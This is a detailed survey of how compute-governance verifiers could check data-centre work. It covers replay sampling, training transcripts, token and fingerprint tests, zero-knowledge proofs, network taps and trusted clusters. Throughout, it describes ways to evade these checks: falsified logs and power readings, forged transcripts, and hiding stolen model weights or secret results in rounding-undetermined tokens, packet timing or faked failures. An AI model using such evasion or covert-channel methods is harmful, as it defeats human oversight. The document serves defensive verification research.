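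Kimpson and colleagues included four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background of their simulation. This makes it more realistic for the invented case, in which the customer has declared similar small runs. But these eight jobs accounted for only a tenth of the peak power, and the main job for the rest. The results therefore suggest that a verifier could find a dominant training run among smaller ones. They give little reason to think that it could find a hidden run that uses a tenth of the cluster while the rest serves users. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also cause a false alarm, and the method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre.

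#### Mixed work and reinforcement learning

Real serving systems handle requests from many users at once, and a chip's load can change from one second to the next. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test this kind of service, or common data-processing jobs, so their false-positive rate could be quite different in a commercial data centre.

Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because it makes inference part of training. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. None of Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs used reinforcement learning, and neither did the training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded.

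Developers often use separate chips for writing answers and updating the weights. Suppose the customer in the invented case used 3,072 chips for writing and 1,024 for updating. A perfect classifier applied to one chip at a time would label three quarters of the cluster as running inference. Each label would be correct, but together they would be misleading about the job, because all 4,096 chips were helping to train one model.

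The verifier would have to look at how the groups of servers worked together. During training, the chips that write answers need fresh copies of the weights, and each copy is about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. The internal traffic records could show these transfers repeating throughout the rental, whereas a finished model rarely needs new weights. The answers written during training would also stay inside the cluster, because no user had asked for them. If the 3,072 chips were writing constantly but the external traffic log showed very little text leaving the building, the verifier could ask the customer to explain who was reading the text.

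## Re-running samples of declared work

Hardware readings can suggest that a chip was serving a model, but they don't confirm the customer's account of the job. The verifier can test that account by repeating part of the work. If the customer says that server 216 answered certain requests on day 12, the verifier can load the same model, feed it the same requests and compare the answers.

### From commitment to comparison

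The customer first has to commit to a record of each job by submitting hashes of the inputs, the code and settings, the outputs and the random seed. The seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so two runs with the same seed make the same choices.

The verifier picks records at random only after that, because a customer that knew the selection in advance could do those jobs honestly and invent the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that the customer has to keep the data behind every hash for as long as it may need to prove compliance. If the customer in the hypothetical case processed 86 trillion tokens, storing them at four bytes each would take about 340 terabytes.

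The customer then supplies the data for the chosen records, and a computer checks it against the hashes and repeats the work. The computer must run where the verifier cannot copy the model and the customer cannot alter the result, for example in a TEE or a facility that both sides trust.

A mismatch alone doesn't prove cheating, so the verifier should first re-run the record on the same type of chip with the same software. If the results still differ, it can ask for intermediate results to find where they diverge. If the customer can't explain the difference, the verifier adds the chip-hours for that record back to the unexplained total.

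### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p, so k independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Frauds that affect a larger share of records take fewer checks to find. About 320 checks give the same chance of finding a fraud that affects 1 per cent of records, and 30 are enough for 10 per cent.

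If each record in the invented case covers one server for one hour, the rental has 1,105,920 records, and a sample of 3,200 covers 0.3 per cent of the work. A customer that falsified 0.1 per cent of the records would gain about 8,850 chip-hours, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is well below the European Commission's rough lower limit for a general-purpose model.

Each record should represent about the same amount of compute. If each record were a whole job, one false record among 1,000 could hide work that used half the cluster's compute, and checking 100 records at random would find it only one time in ten.

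The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many checks. A check can also wrongly reject genuine records. If it rejects 1 per cent of them, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false accusations.

### Replaying a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check training by recording what was in the chips' memory. At random moments, a chip's firmware would pause the work, save the chip's part of the model to the customer's storage, and log a hash of the copy. The timing would be random because, with a fixed schedule, the customer could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. An inspector who later read the hash could demand the copy and an account of the training that produced those weights.

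Shavit calls this account a training transcript. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It trains from the earlier one on the listed data and compares the result with the later one:

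distance between claimed weights and re-run weights < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small hardware differences, which build up as the number of training steps grows.

Suppose one of the customer's declared training runs took 370,000 chip-hours, and its checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 equal segments. Re-running 30 segments would take 11,100 chip-hours, or 3 per cent of the original. This would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a customer that had faked a tenth of the segments. If the customer had faked only 1 per cent, the chance would drop to 26 per cent.

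Few chips need inspecting to find a large run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,250 of the 4,096 chips for the whole rental, so an inspector who picked two chips at random would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, that chip would almost certainly have logged one during the run. But a snapshot from early in the run would show a model whose training compute was still below the limit. Shavit therefore calculates how many inspections are needed to detect runs that reach at least twice the limit. For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and an owner with 100,000 H100s, a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a run requires 771 chip inspections a year.

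#### How a customer could forge a transcript

The technique of re-running segments comes from "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a disputed model. Other researchers soon constructed false transcripts that passed the test. The problem Shavit addresses is harder because the customer has the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to forge a false one than it used for training.

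A customer could claim that the weights in a snapshot are the random starting point of a run that has not yet begun. It could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require developers to generate every model's starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can recalculate them.

Customers could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will record. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during training.

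*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) develops "proof-of-training-data", which aims to establish what data went into a model. It uses tests that need little compute to find suspicious segments of the training run, then retrains those segments. One test looks for sudden changes in the model's error on text kept out of training, and another measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. These tests could catch cheating that random sampling would probably miss. If the customer inserted a secretly trained model into a declared run, only one segment in 1,000 might be false, and 30 random checks would find it just 3 per cent of the time, but the sudden change in the weights could reveal it. However, the paper assumes that the verifier receives the full transcript, and leaves the protection of the customer's data to later work.

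Shavit's scheme also has practical obstacles. The chips need secure firmware that can find the weights in memory, and each checkpoint may take up terabytes. Without snapshots from the 4,096 chips, the verifier could still replay the customer's transcripts, but a genuine transcript might describe a run that took place elsewhere.

### Making replays match exactly

Any tolerance for hardware differences can also let forged results pass, so later researchers have tried to make honest replays identical. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the training, and both sides build a Merkle tree from their saved weights. If the roots differ, the two sides compare branches until they find where the weights first diverged. A judge with little computing power then repeats only that stretch of training and penalises whichever side was wrong.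 Without control over hardware differences, the roots would never match and every honest customer would face a dispute.

*Verde* (2025) narrows a dispute to one training step, then to a single operation within it. To make different GPUs produce identical results, it fixes the order in which they add numbers. This added an overhead of about 60 per cent when training and running a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100. The customer would have to use the fixed order in both the original run and the replay, so the 370,000 chip-hours above would become 592,000. Shavit thought that even a 20 per cent overhead would be much harder for developers to accept than 1 per cent.

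Newer work may reduce that cost. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye would be far too slow for a long run, but a judge could use it to settle a dispute about one multiplication without owning the customer's type of GPU.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses secrecy with a system called AFTUNE. It checks the hashes of the stored training data and checkpoints, then repeats parts of the fine-tuning inside a TEE, in blocks small enough for the TEE's limited resources. *ReplayAudit* studies how to choose which parts to repeat. Before the audit, the trainer seals a record of the model's error and the size of its weight updates, and the auditor uses rankings of those figures to make the choice. Unlike AFTUNE, this method requires the trainer to disclose the model's intermediate states.

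### Why honest answers differ

Replaying an inference request can produce a different answer even though, unlike in training, the weights don't change. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the chip model, its software and how many other users' requests it is handling. *MarginGate* (2026) varied only the number of requests processed together and found that between 0.32 and 1.27 per cent of tokens changed, depending on the language model and the task. One changed token can alter the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always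 chose the most likely token.

Software that fixes the order of additions removes most of this variation on a single type of hardware. When the hardware or software differs, the verifier needs a test that tolerates small differences.

#### Checking each token against the seed

The verifier can feed the request and the finished answer into the model together and check what the model would have chosen at each position, given the request and the answer up to that point. An early difference therefore doesn't affect later comparisons. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is also three to five times faster than generating the answer again.

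At each position, the model gives every possible token a score. Common serving software multiplies a random number for each token by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can recreate the random numbers. It then measures

gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the customer's token

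If the verifier calculates a score of 7.31 for "cat" and 7.30 for "dog", and the customer's output has "dog", the gap is 0.01 and rounding probably explains it. A gap of 4 is suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and sets the threshold for suspicion using honest runs on every type of hardware it accepts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models and found that the customer's and verifier's tokens matched more than 98 per cent of the time. The table gives results for the hardest case, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, with honest runs from different types of GPU. The scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches, and range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

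| Undeclared change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights shortened to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results shortened to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the original run, it could detect the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. Missing that change matters little for compute accounting, but missing reduced weight precision could matter a lot, because a model with 4-bit weights takes up a quarter of the memory of one with 16-bit weights. A customer could declare the 16-bit version, serve the 4-bit one, and free chips for other work.

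Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. They suggest that the server record how it chose each token so the verifier can repeat the procedure.

#### Messages hidden in the answers

A dishonest operator could smuggle data out of a cluster through the tokens that rounding leaves undetermined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a hacked server that hides a stolen model's weights in its replies to users. In its scheme, a trusted server replays a random sample of replies using the logged seeds. Rounding left only about 2 per cent of tokens undetermined in the tests, which greatly limits how much data the replies can hide.

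With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200. The same check would slow a customer that tried to send out the results of secret training by hiding them in the traffic.

The expected number of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. A million honest tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The method also requires complete logs, an uncompromised checking server and a sample that the attacker cannot predict.

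### Fingerprints from inside the model

A verifier can compare the model's internal calculations as well as its words. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects small numbers more. Each record takes 258 bytes, while storing all the last-layer numbers would take 262 kilobytes.

Computers store each of these numbers as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. TOPLOC accepts a record if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits are close where the exponents match. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. The tests therefore produced no false alarms and missed no changes of model or prompt.

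*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC in a real reinforcement-learning run on computers that the organisers did not control. Random checks ran up to 100 times faster than generating the original text, and operators received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. A verifier could use the same approach to check the inference part of a customer's reinforcement learning.

Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit work when the hardware differs. TOPLOC also can't identify which model generated the text. A customer could generate an answer with a small model, then have the declared large model process it only to produce the record. Processing existing text takes less chip time than generating it, so this would leave capacity for undeclared work.

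Karvonen and colleagues developed a smaller fingerprint that detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. It has the same weakness, because it almost never detected a different random seed. They recommend combining it with the token test, which checks how the server chose each token.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

Someone who only sends requests to a hosted model usually cannot see its random seeds or internal calculations. But if the weights are public, they can run their own copy and compare its answers with the host's. This is worth doing because, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains, a host can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or a version with lower-precision weights.

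*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to its own copy of the model, collects many answers from each, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Answers vary by chance even when the models are identical. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, the customer mixes all the answers, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups, and measures the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than in 99 per cent of these random divisions, chance is an unlikely explanation.

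The rank-based test needs only one answer from the host for each prompt. The customer generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with its own copy of the model, then ranks the host's answer among them by how likely the model was to produce it. If the host is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks clustered near one end suggest that the host is running a different model.

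The test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a host that recognises them could send them to the promised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Small changes to the model are also hard to catch. Karvonen and colleagues report that the rank-based test could not reliably detect weights rounded to 8-bit precision.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of their token test on five public services hosting Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so they did not need the seeds. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older format for presenting conversations to the model, which probably explains much of their difference.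 A high score therefore shows that the set-up differs, but not that the host is cheating. A dishonest host could also pass this test by using the promised model only for requests at temperature zero.

Outsiders cannot use these comparisons for a model whose weights are secret, so the developer, or a verifier with access to the model, would have to supply the reference answers.

### Proof without a replay

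A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The customer could use one to prove that its declared model produced an answer without giving the verifier a copy of the weights. The difficulty has been the amount of computation needed to make the proof.

*Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per weight per token. The table also includes an estimate for ordinary inference, assuming two operations per weight per token on an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

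| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, on an A100 | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, on an H100 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, on a newer GPU | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| Ordinary inference, on an H100 | 0.005 | – |

The FlashProve figure counts only the weights the model uses for each token. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement over zkLLM, which dates from 2024.

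Older estimates can make these proofs look even less practical than they are. Ong and Karvonen both cite 18 days for one stage of zkLLM's work on a 2,000-token answer, which they get by multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000. *Sable*'s figure implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. If so, that stage would take about 13 minutes.

At FlashProve's speed, a proof takes about 110 times as long as ordinary inference. Proving all 86 trillion tokens in the invented case, for a model with 70 billion weights, would take about 430,000 H100s 90 days. But the verifier could ask for proofs of only 3,200 randomly chosen answers. At 1,000 tokens each, these would take one H100 about 35 hours, if the proving time per weight were the same for the customer's model.

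Other systems check random parts of the calculation behind each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proves a random selection of the model's matrix multiplications and keeps the weights hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals small random parts of it, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The faster method's proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and includes some of the model's weights.

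Hardware also makes a large difference. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used 32 processor threads and no GPU, and took almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model with fewer than a billion weights.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token challenge for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights added roughly two minutes per billion weights. A training run on 8 trillion tokens contains nearly 16 billion segments of that length, so the verifier could check only a tiny sample. *ReplayAudit* also notes that this method proves properties of the finished model, whereas a replay tests selected parts of the training itself.

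### Undeclared work beside real work

Even if every sampled record passes, the customer may have run something else on the same machines. Kimpson ran the hidden training as a second program beside genuine inference, so replaying the declared answers would not have detected it. Shavit acknowledges the same problem with training transcripts, since a company could disclose genuine transcripts of some runs and keep others secret.

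Replays can still help with the chip-hour accounting, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. If the replays in the invented case showed that the declared work was real but needed only 70 per cent of the chip-hours, the customer would have to explain the other 30 per cent, which at 40 per cent utilisation would be enough for 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To measure how much chip time the declared work needed, the verifier would have to generate some of the answers again one token at a time, on the same type of chip and with a similar number of users. Timing an ordinary inference replay would give too low a figure, because processing a finished answer is several times faster than generating it. The verifier would then suspect an honest customer of using the unexplained time for undeclared work.

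## Checking a host that may itself be cheating

Most of the checks so far rely on the host, which writes the scheduler log, reads the power meters, knows where the cables run and decides who enters the building. If the host is helping the customer hide a training run, its records can no longer be used to check one another. In the invented case, the host could hide training on 40 of the 512 servers by marking them idle in the log, lowering the power readings to match and leaving their traffic out of the switch counts, so that all three records agree.

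A host that installs the verifier's equipment could still cheat, for example by having an electrician run a second power cable around a meter. So the verifier has to inspect the wiring, watch the site afterwards, and find people who might reveal what the instruments don't detect.

A host cheating under a treaty usually wants to stay unnoticed, which gives the verifier an advantage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya calls such a host a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. It cheats only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught. The verifier can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible. If each month's checks had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation, a host that cheated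 for a year would have a 93 per cent chance of being caught.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that this work was within the rules, that the known machines did nothing else, and that there are no hidden machines. A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each a set of methods that could eventually cover all four tasks.

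| Layer | What it could expose | Readiness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False job descriptions and unlisted jobs | Partly present in today's chips, but probably breakable by a state | Honest chip makers, and knowing where chips are made |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared jobs | Taps exist, but the analysis is unsolved | A computer both sides trust, and readable traffic |
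| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More work than the declared jobs needed | Sensors exist, but the analysis is incomplete | Replays of declared work on a computer both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Staff who know the truth and dare to report it |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Could start soon | Access to staff, and their inability to lie well |
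| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | A government with capable spies |

Chips with the right security features could sign a certificate for every job they ran, which would give the verifier more precise evidence than any other layer. But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a government. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020. Makers cannot patch a flaw in the silicon, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

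Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices, which the verifier can keep simple and buy from suppliers it trusts. However, they show a chip's activity only from outside. Tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the connecting hardware, while taps further away miss more of the traffic. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide.

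The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and a secret is hard to keep among so many people. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small, vetted team, and that team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but taps and sensors seem less so, because both need a trusted computer to analyse the results and guards or cameras to prevent tampering. A host that got past those protections could defeat both layers at once. Whistleblowers and interviews provide a different kind of check, because anyone the host orders to bypass a tap could report it.

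### Two other assessments

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and a treaty might cover secret military work. They still see two possible routes, one using the confidential-computing features in existing chips and the other using new equipment on the network. On either route, the host commits to its data by submitting hashes, and a jointly trusted data centre later checks samples.

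Harack and colleagues think teams might design, build and deploy network equipment in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the strongest taps. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different equipment, since a device at the edge of a cluster is much easier to add than a tap on every link inside it. Harack and colleagues also place less weight on staff testimony, which they consider too unreliable to support an agreement on its own.

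Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't available yet. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without waiting for better chips. One of their more promising ideas is to divide a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Each group could still send text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

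In the invented case, this would create 32 groups. Suppose each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second, the rate that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes for chips of this generation. At four bytes per token, each group needs to send about 1 megabyte per second. A 140-gigabyte update to a 70-billion-weight model would take 38 hours to send at that speed, compared with the 38 minutes between INTELLECT-1's exchanges.

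The verifier should require a compact format for answers before setting the limit. Services that stream text to users can wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a limit loose enough to allow that would let the same update through in 46 minutes.

### One packet through a network tap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Its "Secure Gateway Device" sits between the data centre's internal network and the outside world.

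Suppose a user sends a question to the model on server 216. The question travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content. The data centre decrypts the packets on arrival and passes them through the device. The server's answer takes the same path in reverse.

#### Cleaning the packet

The sender can freely choose the numbers in some header fields. For example, a computer opening a connection may pick from about 28,000 port numbers, so its choice can carry almost 15 bits of secret information. The device replaces the chosen number with a random one and keeps a table so that the reply still reaches the right program. It also sets any padding to zero.

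Whoever controls the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the host and the verifier generate them together. Each side's machine picks a number and shares a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. The machines prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them.

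The timing and order of packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly (for example, for 10 milliseconds) and releases them on a fixed schedule. It can also put connections in a fixed order and send the same number of packets for each one.

#### Watching the device through glass

A processor belonging to the verifier hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes out of the building. The host stores the payloads.

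The host needs to know that this processor isn't also sending out its secrets. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, divides the light in the outgoing fibre and gives the host a copy. The host calculates the same hashes from its own data and checks that nothing else is in the signal.

The verifier's processor might still hide information in the exact timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, a machine belonging to the host receives the hashes and sends them out again as a fresh signal. That machine could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

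Both sides have to trust the splitters, but neither has to trust the other's processor. The splitters contain no software or circuits, and Cankaya notes that an inspector can examine their fused glass under a microscope.

#### The later challenge

Suppose each packet carries one token and the device makes one hash for every 150 packets. Server 216 sends an answer of 120 tokens, followed by one of 70. One hash covers all of the longer answer and the first 30 tokens of the shorter one. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and whatever follows.

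Months later, the verifier picks the hash that covers those 150 packets. The host looks up the two questions and sends them, with the model and its settings, to a facility that both sides trust. The facility generates the answers again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the declared job produces exactly the traffic that left the cluster. After enough successful checks, the verifier can argue that the cluster was too busy with declared work to do much else.

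The groups must be large enough that the verifier can't guess their contents from their hashes, as it could with a short log entry. Hashing about 100 packets together makes guessing impractical.

#### Storage and cost

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips running at full speed for a year, using the wasteful 200-byte format to get an upper limit. The table applies the same assumptions to the invented case.

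| | 100,000 chips for a year | 4,096 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| Data the host stores | 1,260 petabytes | 12.7 petabytes |
| Hard drives for that data | €22.5 million | About €230,000 |
| Hashes the verifier stores, one per token | 200 petabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Hashes the verifier stores, one per 150 tokens | 1.3 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

The prices cover only the drives, not the computers that run them or any spare copies. Even at several times these prices, storage would cost little compared with 4,096 H100s, which come to about $123 million at $30,000 each.

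#### What still gets through

The device cannot stop a host from hiding messages in the tokens that rounding leaves undetermined. This leaks about 0.1 bits per token on average. In the worst case, with the hypothetical cluster at full load and the host manipulating every answer, the leak reaches 820 kilobits per second, enough to send a secretly trained 140-gigabyte model out of the building in 16 days. Exact replays would prevent most of this leakage.

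A host can also fake hardware failures and signal information by choosing where an answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send only about a kilobit a day this way. That is far too little to transfer a model, but 10 bits are enough to report which of a thousand secret experiments worked best.

That example also shows the main limit of recording at the boundary, which is that the tap makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out but does not stop the work itself. The tap does not limit secret instructions coming in, since users' questions can contain almost anything. It also does not protect against a hidden radio or a signal on the power line, so the design depends on someone monitoring the whole site.

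Nobody has built the device. The researchers' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while the hypothetical cluster would need roughly 13 gigabits per second under the same worst-case assumptions. Other teams have built header-cleaning equipment that handles 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange already uses network taps to record trades. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

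### A computer that both sides can trust

The replays must run on a computer that protects the host's secrets but that the host cannot tamper with. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide one.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the host controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya would put the facility inside the host's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

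Cankaya's version contains at least three small clusters built from different hardware and software. The host trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters send the same data to all of them. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and determines whether the work followed the rules. The facility releases a result only if all of them agree, and the result normally reveals little more than which hashes passed.

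Fast AI chips are too complicated to trust, so a much simpler computer supervises them in each cluster. It gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the host claims to have got, so the chip has to do the calculation and can't just copy the answer. The simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the host's.

If the host cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. An investigation follows if a replay gives a different answer or if the clusters disagree. When the clusters disagree, the facility also releases nothing. But withholding a result reveals information, so a dishonest cluster could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

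Cankaya prefers three distrusted clusters to one trusted cluster because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. They have small devices that measure a warhead behind a barrier and show only a yes or no, but replaying a large AI model requires far more complicated computers. Using three clusters helps only if they do not share a weakness, which may be difficult to ensure because few companies make chips fast enough for the work.

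#### Objections to the MIRI design

Critics of Cankaya's draft have objected that exact replay is too demanding for the host. One unpredictable software component can change the result, and any update may introduce another. If monitored machines became slow or awkward to use, developers would move honest work to unmonitored ones along with the forbidden work. Cankaya replies that common inference software already gives identical results when the hardware and settings stay the same, and has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights. This answers much of the objection for inference. Training is harder to replay exactly because each step depends on all the earlier ones and far more data moves between the chips.

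False alarms are a more serious problem. Cankaya wants AI "inspector agents" to judge whether a model's answers reveal a forbidden use, and expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If the agents wrongly flagged one innocent job in a thousand, a million jobs a day would produce 1,000 false alarms. A cheat could hide among them and dismiss a real detection as another error. Deterrence theory assumes that getting caught has consequences, and these would be weaker if nobody believed the alarms. Cankaya acknowledges the problem but leaves the procedure for settling such disputes to later negotiation.

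The design also works poorly for training that spans several data centres, because the links between them carry too much data to record in full. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random moments that the host cannot predict. Other critics would start with a cheaper method, such as classifying work from readings that hosts already collect, and add detailed evidence later. That would be quicker but would again rely on the host's own readings.

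### New chips or added equipment

A monitor next to a chip could show what that chip is doing, which a tap at the edge of the cluster cannot. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place each AI chip in a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor" that checks the data going in and out. Several of these processors could add up their counts and sign a statement that a model's training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure. Opening the case would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the chip.

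*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that the processor, unlike a tap, could also enforce rules by refusing to run a large job without a licence. But whoever controlled the rules could switch off another country's chips, so the paper suggests that changes to the rules might require approval from several governments.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways of adding these functions. Building them into new chips would give the best security but take the longest. The paper estimates that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop being useful for the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If chip makers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

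Engineers could instead add a guarantee processor to existing servers, for instance by replacing the network card, through which data leaves the server. This would suit the invented case, where the 4,096 H100s are already built. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an add-on for checking location would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. However, an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip.

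New firmware or ordinary software would be faster still, but would rely on the chip's existing security. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the maker's signature. A vulnerable chip then accepts the false firmware.

Cankaya would give up on making AI chips that rival governments can both trust. This position is persuasive for AI chips, but less so for a guarantee processor, which can be far simpler. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly produce simple verification chips in older factories, where they wouldn't have to expose the most valuable manufacturing secrets.

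None of the complete systems is ready to use, although many of their parts exist.

| Part | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and network taps | Commercial use |
| Header cleaning | Working equipment at 100 gigabits per second, but under one party's control |
| Complete gateway that both sides can watch | Software simulation |
| Exact replay of inference | Demonstration on a 4-billion-weight model |
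| Facility with three separately trusted clusters | Design, with much simpler forerunners in nuclear inspection |
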